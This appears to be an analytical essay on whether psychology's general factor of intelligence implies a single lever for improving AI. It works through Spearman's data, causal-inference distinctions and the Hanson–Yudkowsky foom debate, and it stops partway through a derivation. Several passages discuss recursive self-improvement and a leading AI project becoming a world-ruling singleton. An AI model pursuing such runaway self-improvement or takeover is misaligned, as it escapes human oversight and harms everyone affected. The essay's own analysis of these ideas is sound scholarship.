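# Does a General Factor of Intelligence Imply a Single Lever for Improving AI?

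## The intelligence explosion argument and the general factor

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because each generation of systems helps design a better one. Some arguments for an intelligence explosion assume that a lever exists, meaning a quantity or process that someone can change to raise most or all abilities. If many abilities all depended on one underlying quantity, a machine that raised this quantity in its successor would make the successor better at everything at once, including building machines. The general factor, usually written *g*, looks like evidence for such a lever. It is a number that psychologists compute from many test scores to capture what those scores have in common across a group of people.

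### Good's argument

The classic statement is a single paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
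3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the sequence would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that many have since questioned this. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares the problem to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In AI, the counterpart of k is the return on each round of improvement. If the first round brings a gain of 10 units and each later gain is half the one before, the total never passes 20. This dispute is about the size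 of the returns, but even if they are high, there is a separate problem of what exactly is being improved.

The assumption that intelligence is a single quantity enters at step 4, with the word "better". Step 3 is safe, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity beats them at designing machines. The sequence can then continue as long as each successor is better at designing machines. But to pull further ahead of people in general, a successor must also be better at chemistry, persuasion, military planning and everything else. Good uses "better" for both kinds of improvement. His definition in step 1 makes the first machine superior in every activity, but it gives no such guarantee for later machines, or for the real machines, with uneven abilities, that engineers would have to build on the way to the first one. Inferring "better at everything" from "better at design"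 is easy only if intelligence is a single quantity.

Later restatements make that assumption more openly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes a machine that improves "its own intelligence", which makes it better at improving its own intelligence, and the cycle repeats. The philosopher David Chalmers even gives the increase a symbol, δ. Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, meaning the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, in many different fields, without wasting computation. This definition makes breadth part of what intelligence means, but it does not show that abilities in different fields improve together. Yudkowsky himself warns that choosing a definition does not change what happens.

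In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence sometimes rely on ranking all intelligences along one line. A graph of intelligence over time presupposes such a ranking, and they doubt that a non-arbitrary one exists. Anyone can list kinds of task, weight them, and add up a score, but another set of weights, about as plausible, will give a very different score. They allow that a real and measurable general intelligence underlying performance across many domains would partly solve this problem, but they don't think anyone has established that there is one. Many psychologists would reply that the general factor, proposed in 1904, is a candidate.

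### Spearman's finding

The candidate comes from Charles Spearman, an English psychologist. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared children's standing in school subjects with their performance on very simple sensory tests, such as telling two nearly identical tones apart. His best-known figures come from a preparatory school for boys. The sample was only thirty-three pupils, and the chief result rests on the twenty-two who took music lessons. Boys who ranked high in classics tended to rank high in French, English and mathematics and, less strongly, in pitch discrimination and music. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to go together. All fifteen correlations among the six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40, between pitch discrimination and music, to 0.83, between classics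 and French.

Spearman then tried to correct for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. He divided the average correlation between two groups of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. For the two musical measures and the four school subjects, this gives 0.56 / √(0.40 × 0.71), slightly above 1. A second method gave 0.96, and he took the true value to be 1, meaning that whatever the musical measures had in common was the same thing the school subjects had in common. He concluded that branches of intellectual activity that are at all dissimilar correlate only because each draws to some degree on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

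The bracket leaves open whether one thing or several things lie behind the correlations. Spearman also wrote that his law needed far more evidence before anyone could accept it as a general principle, and he had already found cases where it did not hold. Two exercises in Latin and two in French shared more within each language than the common function could explain. About a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair.

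### The one-factor model

The idea translates into a short equation, the one-factor model. For each person and each test,

score = loading × *g* + specific part.

Scores and *g* are standardized to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Each person has one value of *g*, which contributes to their score on every test. A test's loading is the same for everybody and equals its correlation with *g*. The specific part is everything in a score that the test doesn't share with the other tests in the set, including measurement error. The model assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, so two tests can correlate only through *g*, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

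Spearman's four school subjects show how this works. "English" here covers the lessons that the school held in English, such as history and geography.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |
| **Loading on *g*** | **0.95** | **0.86** | **0.81** | **0.77** |

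A reader can calculate the loading of classics by hand by multiplying its correlation with French by its correlation with English, then dividing by the correlation of French with English. If each correlation is a product of two loadings, the French and English loadings cancel, leaving the square of the classics loading: 0.83 × 0.78 / 0.67 = 0.97, which has a square root of 0.98. The same calculation gives 0.93 with French and mathematics, and 0.92 with English and mathematics. The three answers would be identical if the model held exactly. They are close, and the set of loadings that best fits the whole table puts classics at 0.95. Multiplying these loadings in pairs reproduces every correlation in the table to within 0.03. Because only four loadings have to fit six correlations, many conceivable tables would not allow such a close fit.

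The loadings can be used to predict how a boy will do in each subject. A boy one standard deviation above average on *g* should be, on average, 0.95 standard deviations above average in classics and 0.77 in mathematics. Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of the variance in that subject (the differences among the boys) that is associated with *g*. This share is about 90 percent for classics and 59 percent for mathematics, and it averages 72 percent over the four subjects.

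### How much *g* accounts for in people

That figure is unusually high, probably because four subjects at one school are so similar. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, put the usual share at about 40 percent when people with a wide range of ability take a varied set of tests. They rely mainly on the psychologist John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies, including some by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor. In every study, the tests correlated positively and a general component accounted for around 40 percent of the differences in performance, sometimes more. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60 percent. The rest comes partly from broad domains such as memory, reasoning and speed, whose tests correlate especially strongly with one another, and partly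 from the individual tests and error. So most of the variation in a typical set of tests may well lie outside *g*.

Psychologists call the pattern of all-positive correlations the positive manifold. It guarantees a general factor of a sort. As *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* explains, if all the tests correlate positively, each must also correlate positively with the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance, which researchers often use to measure *g*. Deary and his co-authors rightly reject the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's dismissal of *g* as a necessary product of the statistical method. The method extracts a general factor from positive correlations, but it does not make the correlations positive. People who are strong in one area could have tended to be weak in another, but they do not. The choice of tests also makes little difference to *g*, since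 when a large group takes two different and varied sets, the two resulting factors rank people in much the same way.

Researchers disagree about what causes the correlations. Most treat *g* as a real attribute that causes people to do well or badly on the tests, but rival explanations account for the correlations without such an attribute. Deary and colleagues regard *g* as a thoroughly replicated statistical finding, but write that the cause of the correlations is still a mystery.

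### Language models and benchmarks

AI developers now produce tables of scores much like Spearman's, but for models instead of schoolboys. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, developers give the network an enormous amount of text and have it predict each word, or fragment of a word, from those before it. The loss measures how badly it predicts. For each fragment, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to what actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers slightly to lower the loss. A finished model's "pretraining loss" is its average loss on text it has not seen, and lower is better.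 Scale means the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation that developers use for training. In the next stage, post-training, developers shape the pretrained model with chosen examples or with rewards for success (reinforcement learning). According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from this later stage. Developers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers.

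Put models in the rows and benchmarks in the columns, and the calculation that gave classics a loading of 0.95 will give one to a coding test. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a general factor appears here too. This makes it tempting to reason as follows:

1. Scores on many different abilities correlate positively.
2. So one quantity lies behind all of them.
3. So improving that quantity improves them all.

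If this inference is sound, it repairs step 4 of Good's argument. A machine that became a better designer by increasing the common quantity would also become a better chemist and strategist, and so would each of its successors. More than a century of data supports the premise for people, but everything after the first "so" goes beyond those data. Spearman ranked the boys as they were and did not test whether raising *g* in any of them would improve their classics and mathematics.

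## Robin Hanson's argument that intelligence has no one place to improve

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the inference from *g* to a single lever, and he also thinks that no such lever exists. He developed this view in a long dispute with Yudkowsky that began in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared, and included an in-person debate in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is a nickname for an intelligence explosion so fast and local that one AI system overtakes the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 after reading *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that treats such an explosion as a serious possibility. A web collection, *Our Future*, reprints Hanson's main posts on the subject.

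### The argument step by step

Hanson gives the fullest version in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014). Its steps are:

1. Intelligence is ability at mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules (parts with particular jobs), and most tasks need many modules.
3. So a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules.
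4. So "there's no one place to improve it".

The first step cannot support the conclusion by itself. The temperature of a house is an average over its rooms, yet one boiler can raise it. An average has no single lever only if its components depend on separate causes, and Hanson needs steps 2 and 3 to show that this is true of mental abilities.

Hanson thinks evolution filled the human brain with useful modules and honed them well. Programmers have spent some seventy years building libraries of software modules, which he describes as slow work because software is fragile. A module that works in one setting often fails in a slightly different one, so much of what programmers invent is a variation on something they already had, adapted to a new context. In *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010) he compared minds to cities. A city works well when people get a great many interdependent details right,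 so nobody expects a theorist to discover a deep mathematical theory of cities and use it to design one vastly better than New York. He expects the same to be true of minds.

A single improvement would then achieve little. Suppose, for illustration, that a mind has 1,000 modules, that each task draws equally on 300 of them, and that the score on a task is the sum of its modules' contributions. If an engineer makes one module 50 percent better, the tasks that use it improve by about 0.17 percent, and the average over all tasks rises by 0.05 percent. To raise the average by 50 percent, engineers would have to make all 1,000 modules 50 percent better.

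This result depends on the modules being equal and separate. If one of them trained the other 999, it would be the place to improve, and step 4 would not follow. Hanson does not prove that no such module exists, but he thinks experience is evidence against it. He writes that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice of architecture (how a system's parts fit together overall) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Those nine years ended around 1994, long before anyone trained a large language model.

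### Hanson on the general factor

Hanson addresses *g* because his opponents cite it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that lists four facts about people that believers in a local intelligence explosion cite. People can do many different mental tasks, they outperform other primates, a common IQ factor explains why their abilities correlate, and their reasoning shows many biases. Believers take these facts as evidence that some very powerful set of innovations in AI architecture remains to be discovered.

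Hanson accepts that the general factor exists but disputes what it shows. In the 2014 post he remarks that a common *g* would appear in people's performance even if their modules varied independently. If two tasks use some of the same modules, a person in whom those modules are good will tend to do well on both. He makes the same point in the book, citing a 2012 study by Hampshire and others for the claim that many distinct modules contribute to each task. A reader of Muehlhauser's page complained that the works Hanson cites support his assertions much less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

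The remark about *g* doesn't need evidence about brains, though, because Hanson uses it to show that a general factor can exist without a lever, and a possible case is enough to show that. It cannot establish that there is no lever. People might differ only in their modules while all depending equally on something else that an engineer could improve, such as the way nerve cells learn. A process that works identically in everybody adds nothing to the correlations between abilities, however much those abilities depend on it.

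### The sedated person

Hanson also argues against a single lever with a parody. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he imagines someone who discovers a grand unified theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve their health, wealth and organisation, and then the theory itself. After several rounds they can build a better business or a better army, and perhaps rule the world. Hanson thinks this sounds silly because betterness is mostly a concept about what people want, and he sees little reason to expect a powerful theory of it. He thinks people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in almost the same way, to mean having a great many useful mental capabilities.

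Hanson admits that some changes raise many capabilities at once. If a drug leaves a person hardly able to think, removing it can suddenly improve a great many of their mental abilities, so removing it counts as a lever. But he classes the drug as an artificial restriction, and he thinks that once such restrictions are gone, it is very hard to improve many different capacities together.

Suppose a person's score on each task is *s* × *m*, where *m* is the quality of the modules for that task and *s* is how awake the person is, from 0 to 1. Someone whose modules are worth 40, 60 and 80 points on three tasks will score 20, 30 and 40 when half sedated (*s* = 0.5). Waking them fully raises *s* to its maximum of 1 and doubles all three scores. After that, the only way to raise the scores further is to improve the modules, task by task.

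The same example applies to *g*. If doctors sedate half the patients in a ward and then test everybody, patients who do badly on one test will tend to do badly on all of them, and a strong general factor will appear. It will have a single cause, the sedation, which the doctors can reverse. But reversing it won't raise the scores of patients who were already awake. So even when a general factor reflects a lever, that lever may only bring the people at the bottom up to normal.

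Hanson argues that a lever works only up to normal because theories that help people improve capabilities usually cover a narrow range, and very general and useful ones are rare. That is plausible for adult brains, which evolution has already tuned, but in using the word "artificial" he assumes a normal state to return to, which a machine under construction doesn't have. If its builders have given it too little of something all its parts need, such as computing power, supplying more is like letting the drug wear off, and nobody can tell in advance where the gains will stop.

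Hanson himself writes in the 2014 post that hardware advances seem to drive most software innovation, because good ideas usually have to wait until hardware is cheap enough. Cheaper hardware would then improve many programs at once, so it looks like a lever, though a small team could not keep it to itself.

### Is "intelligence" as empty as "betterness"?

A commenter on the 2011 post objected that the parody compares unlike things. The commenter argued that a general mechanism of betterness is incoherent, because what makes a better cup of tea has nothing in common with what makes a better car or a better planet. Intelligent behaviour, in the commenter's view, does come from mechanisms, and it makes sense to ask whether someone could improve them in a way that raises performance generally. Hanson answered that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is pretty much a comprehensive theory of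 betterness, and that such theories can exist but are unlikely to add great power.

The reader is right about the parody. A person's hair, investments and army share no machinery, whereas a person uses the same brain for chemistry and chess. This makes a general improvement conceivable, but it doesn't show that a brain or a program has any part whose improvement would make it better at everything else. Hanson says he isn't calling a powerful theory of intelligence impossible, but he wants clearer indications that one exists before he takes the fear especially seriously.

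### Yudkowsky's candidate for a lever

Yudkowsky thought that the human species was such an indication. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of how the debaters' predictions have turned out, quotes him as saying that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was "almost certainly algorithmic", although human brains are about four times as big. Humans outcompete all other animals, even though those animals have had millions of years longer to master their ways of life, and he attributed this to the architecture of the human mind. He expected about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, to take AI from below human level to far above it.

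Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could build a machine with roughly human ability at biological research and nothing else. He compared this to an economy that can manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He thought that whatever made the machine good at biology would also let it learn many other jobs. If so, architecture corresponds to the one module that trains the other 999.

In the *Age of Em* passage, Hanson instead argues that human and primate brains seem to differ only modestly, and that humans won mainly by sharing culture. There is plausibly a threshold at which a species can copy discoveries well enough for them to accumulate, so a small difference in brains can have enormous consequences. In his account, the difference at first let humans innovate faster and did not directly make them perform better. He adds that people are still bad at most mental tasks that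 were irrelevant to their ancestors, which one would not expect from an all-purpose architecture. In the debate, he also imagined humans with a better mental architecture living isolated in a forest. He argued that ordinary people would still outcompete them because ordinary people have everything their society has built up.

This is a good reply to the idea that a better architecture would quickly produce a dominant mind, but a weaker reply to the idea of a lever. If the ability to learn from others eventually made humans better at toolmaking, medicine, navigation and nearly everything else, then one change did raise most abilities, even though it took a whole society and many generations. Hanson comes close to accepting this in *AI Risk, Again* (2023), where he allows that, in a sense, the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably resulted from a single underlying innovation.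 He denies that this resembles foom, because in each case large parts of the world advanced together.

### Two separate claims

Hanson tends to conflate whether a single lever exists with whether the world advances together. In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, he concludes directly from there being "no one place to improve it" that no single project could plausibly raise its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world could. He cares most about this second claim because it contradicts Bostrom, who thinks a takeoff is more likely to be fast (minutes, hours or days) or moderate (months or years) than slow (decades or centuries). Bostrom expects that, without extensive collaboration, the leading project would probably become a "singleton" that rules the world.

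Hanson asks how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could out-innovate everybody else. Better software may well make it easier to write better software, but if this helps outsiders nearly as much, the project gains little advantage. He draws an analogy with industry, which needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal might have imagined a single blacksmith forging one and using it to make the whole town submit to him.

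Either claim could be true without the other, and only the claim about levers has anything to do with *g*. If better chips raised every ability of every AI system, and anyone could buy them, there would be a lever but no runaway project. A company with an enormous workforce of AI programmers might also improve thousands of modules one at a time and leave its rivals behind without any lever. Hanson doubts the runaway project, but he still expects machines to become better than people at pretty much all mental tasks eventually. He thinks an economy dominated by AI may double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

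### Hanson's forecasts and later AI

Several of Hanson's forecasts now look wrong. In the debate, he praised Cyc, a project to build an intelligent system by entering facts about the world into a database by hand, and he thought emulations of scanned human brains were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts both against him. In 2014 he wrote that people were bad at making software that makes more software, and that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from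 1 percent five months earlier.

These mistakes are mostly about timing, and they barely weaken the argument about levers, because a machine made of thousands of separately improved modules could arrive early or late. A less famous prediction from 2014 matters more. Hanson wrote that, to be much better at learning, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Since then, AI developers have largely converged on one design, a type of neural network called the transformer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that an improvement in how transformers work would help with speech recognition, language modelling, image recognition and more.

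The review counts this in Hanson's favor, because he had predicted that rival projects would come to share their improvements, while Yudkowsky had expected most improvements to stay with the project that made them. That is fair on the question of a runaway project, but the same fact counts against Hanson's claim that intelligence has no one place to improve, because a change that helps with speech, text and images improves several abilities at once. The review also credits him with seeing that computing power would matter more than Yudkowsky expected, which also suggests that many abilities share a common input.

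Yudkowsky has since cited the breadth of language models as support for his side. He says humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they can design cars. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had a simpler architecture than he expected and generalised more widely than he had argued. The reviewer searched the text of the debate for the car example and did not find it, and doubts that Yudkowsky clearly predicted that simple architectures would generalise. GPT-3 still poses a difficulty for Hanson's argument, whether or not Yudkowsky predicted it.

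Hanson has conceded part of this. In *Foom Update* (2022) he granted that recent systems suggest "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not obviously more than in most earlier AI. In 2023 he responded to the suggestion that models trained to predict the next word could match or exceed people if they had enough data and hardware. He said this would not be enough for a foom, because the system would also need great skill at designing and testing new architectures. His reply addresses the claim about a runaway project, but not whether there is a single lever for improving AI. His posts of September and October 2026 on *Overcoming Bias* are mostly about how cultures drift, and their titles don't indicate whether he has changed his mind about levers.

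Hanson's view that progress comes from many small details has held up better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to Yudkowsky's handful of deep insights. But both men tended to treat the size of an insight and the breadth of its effects as one question, and a small improvement can have broad effects. A slightly better training method may raise every ability a little, and a hundred such methods would add up to general progress without any great discovery.

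Hanson's remark about *g* does not depend on any of these forecasts, because it concerns how correlations can arise. His claim that intelligence has "no one place to improve it", which is about how minds and machines work, has become much harder to defend for machines since 2014, because a single learning method has spread across speech, text and images.

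## The difference between a summary, a common cause and a lever

The general factor in the ward of sedated patients reflects a lever, but other general factors reflect none. The inference from correlated scores to a lever runs together three things that need separate definitions:

- A summary is a number that someone computes from a set of scores and that preserves much of what the scores have in common.
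- A common cause of variation is something that differs between the members of a group and makes their scores on many tests differ together.
- A lever, as before, is a quantity or process that someone can change to raise most or all abilities.

### Observing and setting

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, uses a notation that distinguishes observing a value from setting it. The operator do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside and letting whatever depends on X respond, while leaving everything else as it was. For example, P(rain | barometer low) is the chance of rain on days when a barometer reads low, and it is high. If someone forces the needle down, the chance of rain is P(rain | do(barometer low)), which is no higher than usual.

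For mental tests, E(score | *g* = 1) is the average score of people whose *g* happens to be one standard deviation above the mean. In the one-factor model, it equals the test's loading. E(score | do(*g* = 1)) is the average score if somebody set everyone's *g* to that level. For *g* to be a lever, this second average would have to be high on most tests. It cannot be calculated from Spearman's correlations, and depending on what *g* is, it may not have a definite value.

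### A summary need not be a cause

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi reduces ten attributes of different car models to two factors that together describe 83 percent of the variance. The leading factor correlates positively with every attribute except fuel economy, including price, engine size, length, weight and horsepower, so it amounts to the car's size. A car's score on this factor is a weighted sum of its attributes, so an engineer can raise the score only by changing those attributes, for example by fitting a larger engine.

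Denny Borsboom (2006) makes the same point about principal components, the weighted sums that researchers often use to measure *g*. The scores determine the component, much as the items on a test determine its total, so the component cannot cause the scores. In *what the general factor of intelligence is and isn't*, Tal Yarkoni compares the procedure to compressing a novel into a zip file. The file is small because the text contains repeated patterns, but looking at the file doesn't reveal the plot. Eric Turkheimer, in Cato Unbound's *The Fundamental Intuition*, likens *g* to a line of longitude. If abilities vary along several dimensions, one axis will always capture more of the shared variation than any other, but other sets of axes would locate people just as well.

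This limits what the calculation can reveal and leaves open whether *g* has a single cause. Shalizi says so too, though he rejects *g* because he thinks it fits badly with neuroscience and cognitive psychology. Part of the confusion is that psychologists use *g* both for a weighted sum of scores and for the unobserved quantity that supposedly produces those scores in the one-factor equation. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that it makes sense to treat the sum as an estimate of the quantity only if the quantity exists, since an estimate is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a true value. Whether the quantity exists depends on facts about people. A model that fits well is weak evidence for it, because many other mechanisms, including some with thousands of independent causes, would produce much the same correlations.

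### A common cause need not be a lever

Suppose children aged six to twelve all take the same tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and memory. The older children will tend to do better on every test. If each test correlates 0.8 with age, and the tests have nothing else in common, any two of them will correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a strong general factor will appear. Among children of exactly the same age, the correlations will vanish. Age is the common cause of the variation here, but it isn't a lever, because a teacher can't change a child's age.

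*Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) divides the states that epidemiologists study as causes into modifiable and non-modifiable ones. Some statisticians accept the stricter slogan "no causation without manipulation", which would mean that age causes nothing. Pearl rejects the slogan and counts a variable as a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can change it. By that standard, age can be a cause of children's scores even though a teacher cannot change it to raise them.

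Age partly stands for things that people can change, such as years of schooling, but people can change a bundle of causes in different ways with different results. Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In their invented population, about 48 percent of people have heart disease. If a drug brings total cholesterol to a medium level by making LDL high and HDL low, the figure rises to 80 percent. If another drug reaches the same total with low LDL and high HDL, it falls to 10 percent. The intervention do(total cholesterol = medium) therefore has no single effect. A randomised trial would not expose the problem, because researchers would only get the result for the drug they used.

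If *g* is also a total of several separate qualities, nobody can predict the effect of raising it without knowing which quality will increase, unless the effect depends only on the total. When Spirtes and Scheines change their figures so that the risk depends only on the total, every way of reaching the medium level gives the same risk, 30 percent.

Pearl thinks objections of this kind often go too far. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality, since people who reach the same weight through diet or through exercise may have different chances of dying. Pearl replies that tyre pressure has a clear effect on how bumpy a ride is, although nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas. His reply would also answer the objection to *g* if the many influences on test scores all acted through a single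 state in the brain, analogous to tyre pressure, but nobody has identified such a state.

### A lever need not produce a factor

All mental abilities depend on oxygen. Yet healthy people at sea level have nearly as much of it in their blood as the blood can carry, so oxygen does not explain why some of them do better on tests than others. Suppose that one extra unit of some cause *C* raises the score on one test by *a* points and the score on another by *b* points, and that *C* is unrelated to everything else that affects the scores. Then *C* adds

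*a* × *b* × Var(*C*)

to the covariance of the two tests (their correlation before standardizing), where Var(*C*) is the variance of *C* in the group. If everyone has the same amount, the variance is zero and *C* adds nothing, however large *a* and *b* are. The strength of a factor thus depends on how much its cause happens to vary in the group. The power of a lever depends on how far somebody can move it.

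Extra oxygen would probably do little for healthy people at sea level, so it is not much of a lever there. But if volunteers sat in a chamber of thin air until they all had the same low level of oxygen in their blood, giving them more would raise many of their abilities together. Oxygen would still not produce a general factor among them, because they don't differ in it.

The improvement would be uneven. *Effects of Acute Hypoxic Exposure in Simulated Altitude in Healthy Adults* (Ramírez-delaCruz, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) pooled 37 studies in which 925 people breathed low-oxygen air, on average for about an hour at the equivalent of 3,500 metres. Memory fell by 0.93 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.17 to 1.68). Reaction time worsened by 0.23 standard deviations and accuracy by 0.20, while attention hardly changed.

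Post, Heijn and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of cognitive function tests to acute hypoxia in healthy subjects*, counted how often each kind of test detected an impairment across 38 studies. Tests of recognising verbal material after a delay detected one 83 percent of the time and tests of sustained attention 47 percent, while a test of matching symbols to digits detected none in five experiments. Impairments in reasoning and working memory became more common as the oxygen shortage grew, mainly once blood oxygen saturation fell below 80 percent. *Acute normobaric hypoxia as a reversible probe of oxygen-limitation contributions* reports that working memory is impaired at a milder shortage in middle-aged adults than in younger ones. Oxygen is therefore a lever on many abilities in people who are badly short of it, but on only some in people who are slightly short.

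### Physical fitness

Physical fitness is a good test of these definitions because people understand the body better than the mind. In the general population, people who can lift more also tend to sprint faster and run for longer. An average of strength, speed and endurance is therefore a useful summary, and a gym could use it to guess how a member will do on a test they haven't taken.

Yarkoni would bet that if 500 healthy young adults tried sixteen sports, a strong general factor of athleticism would appear. He thinks it "flatly absurd" to suppose that a single physiological variable would explain it. The factor would summarize the effects of many causes, including height, oxygen capacity, reaction time, fine motor control and balance. Balance alone depends on the eyes, the vestibular system of the inner ear and the cerebellum.

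General fitness also has a lever. Regular exercise improves people's capacity for many activities and, as Yarkoni points out, does so by changing many things in the body at once. People can therefore raise general fitness even though it has no single cause, and the general factor does not imply that it has one. Exercise can also raise fitness without explaining why people differ in it. If every member of a platoon trained equally hard, exercise would add nothing to the correlations between strength, speed and endurance, even if it made all the soldiers much fitter.

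Exercise can improve many aspects of fitness or only some, depending on who does it and how. A sedentary office worker who takes up rowing will probably gain strength, speed and endurance. A marathon runner who spends the winter building muscle may gain strength but lose endurance, even though the two are correlated in the general population.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

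The correlation between strength and endurance describes how people differ from one another, while what happened to the runner over the winter is a change within one person. Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists often move from differences between people to claims about what happens inside an individual, and that the standard models don't justify this. In their view, the sentence "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" only compares Einstein with other, less intelligent people, although it seems to describe what intelligence did inside him. With height, a change within one person does have the same effect as a difference between two people, since platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown that this holds for intelligence.

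They also describe how Einstein would continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 on a test. He reads the item, holds the numbers in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. Intelligence is not one of the steps. Two people with the same *g* may fail an item for different reasons, one because he cannot remember a series of patterns and the other because he cannot picture a shape rotating.

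Even if a factor model fits the differences between people well, the same structure may not exist in each person. Borsboom and colleagues report simulations by Molenaar and co-workers, who generated artificial people whose abilities were organised differently, with one factor in some and two or more in others. When they compared these people at a single moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted excellently, even if most of the individuals had some other structure.

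The argument is weaker where Borsboom and colleagues write that a person's position on *g* is a constant in these models and so cannot be a cause. In Pearl's framework, a quantity that has never changed can still have an effect if someone changes it. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable (an unobserved quantity such as *g*) must be a cause within individuals if it is a cause at all. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that the objection shows how strong such models' assumptions are. Both sides can agree that comparisons between people don't establish what will happen when one person changes.

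In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested 101 adults aged 20 to 31 on nine tasks covering speed, memory and working memory, in about 100 sessions over six months. As is typically found, people who did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The researchers then asked whether someone who did better than usual on one task on a particular day also did better than usual on the rest.

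They measured how evenly all nine tasks contributed to the leading factor, on a scale where 3 means perfectly evenly. The score was 2.93 for differences between people and 2.08 for changes within a person. The within-person score fell to 1.06 when they removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. The pattern within a person also varied a good deal between participants. With the trends removed, the correlations between people predicted a person's good and bad days no better than guessing that person's average on almost all the tasks.

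This is good evidence that the two structures differ, but only indirect evidence about levers. Daily changes depend on temporary things such as motivation, and a lasting, deliberate improvement might spread further. The higher figure of 2.08 doesn't show that it would, because the participants practised all nine tasks. Their scores could have risen together even if practising one task didn't improve the others.

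### The test of proportional effects

If researchers can change something deliberately, they can check whether the change works through *g* by comparing the gains on different tests. The statisticians VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, derive the condition that the gains must meet. Suppose that researchers randomly choose which people receive a treatment. The two groups are then alike on average beforehand, so a later difference between them estimates the effect of the treatment. Suppose also that the one-factor model holds and that the treatment affects scores only by raising *g*. The derivation is short:

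1. In each group, the average score on a test equals its loading × the group's average *g*, plus the average of the specific part.
2. The treatment leaves the specific parts alone, so their average is the same in both groups.
3. Subtracting one group's average score from the other's therefore gives gain = loading × rise in *g*.
4. The rise in *g* is the same whichever test one looks at, so gain ÷ loading must be the same for every test.

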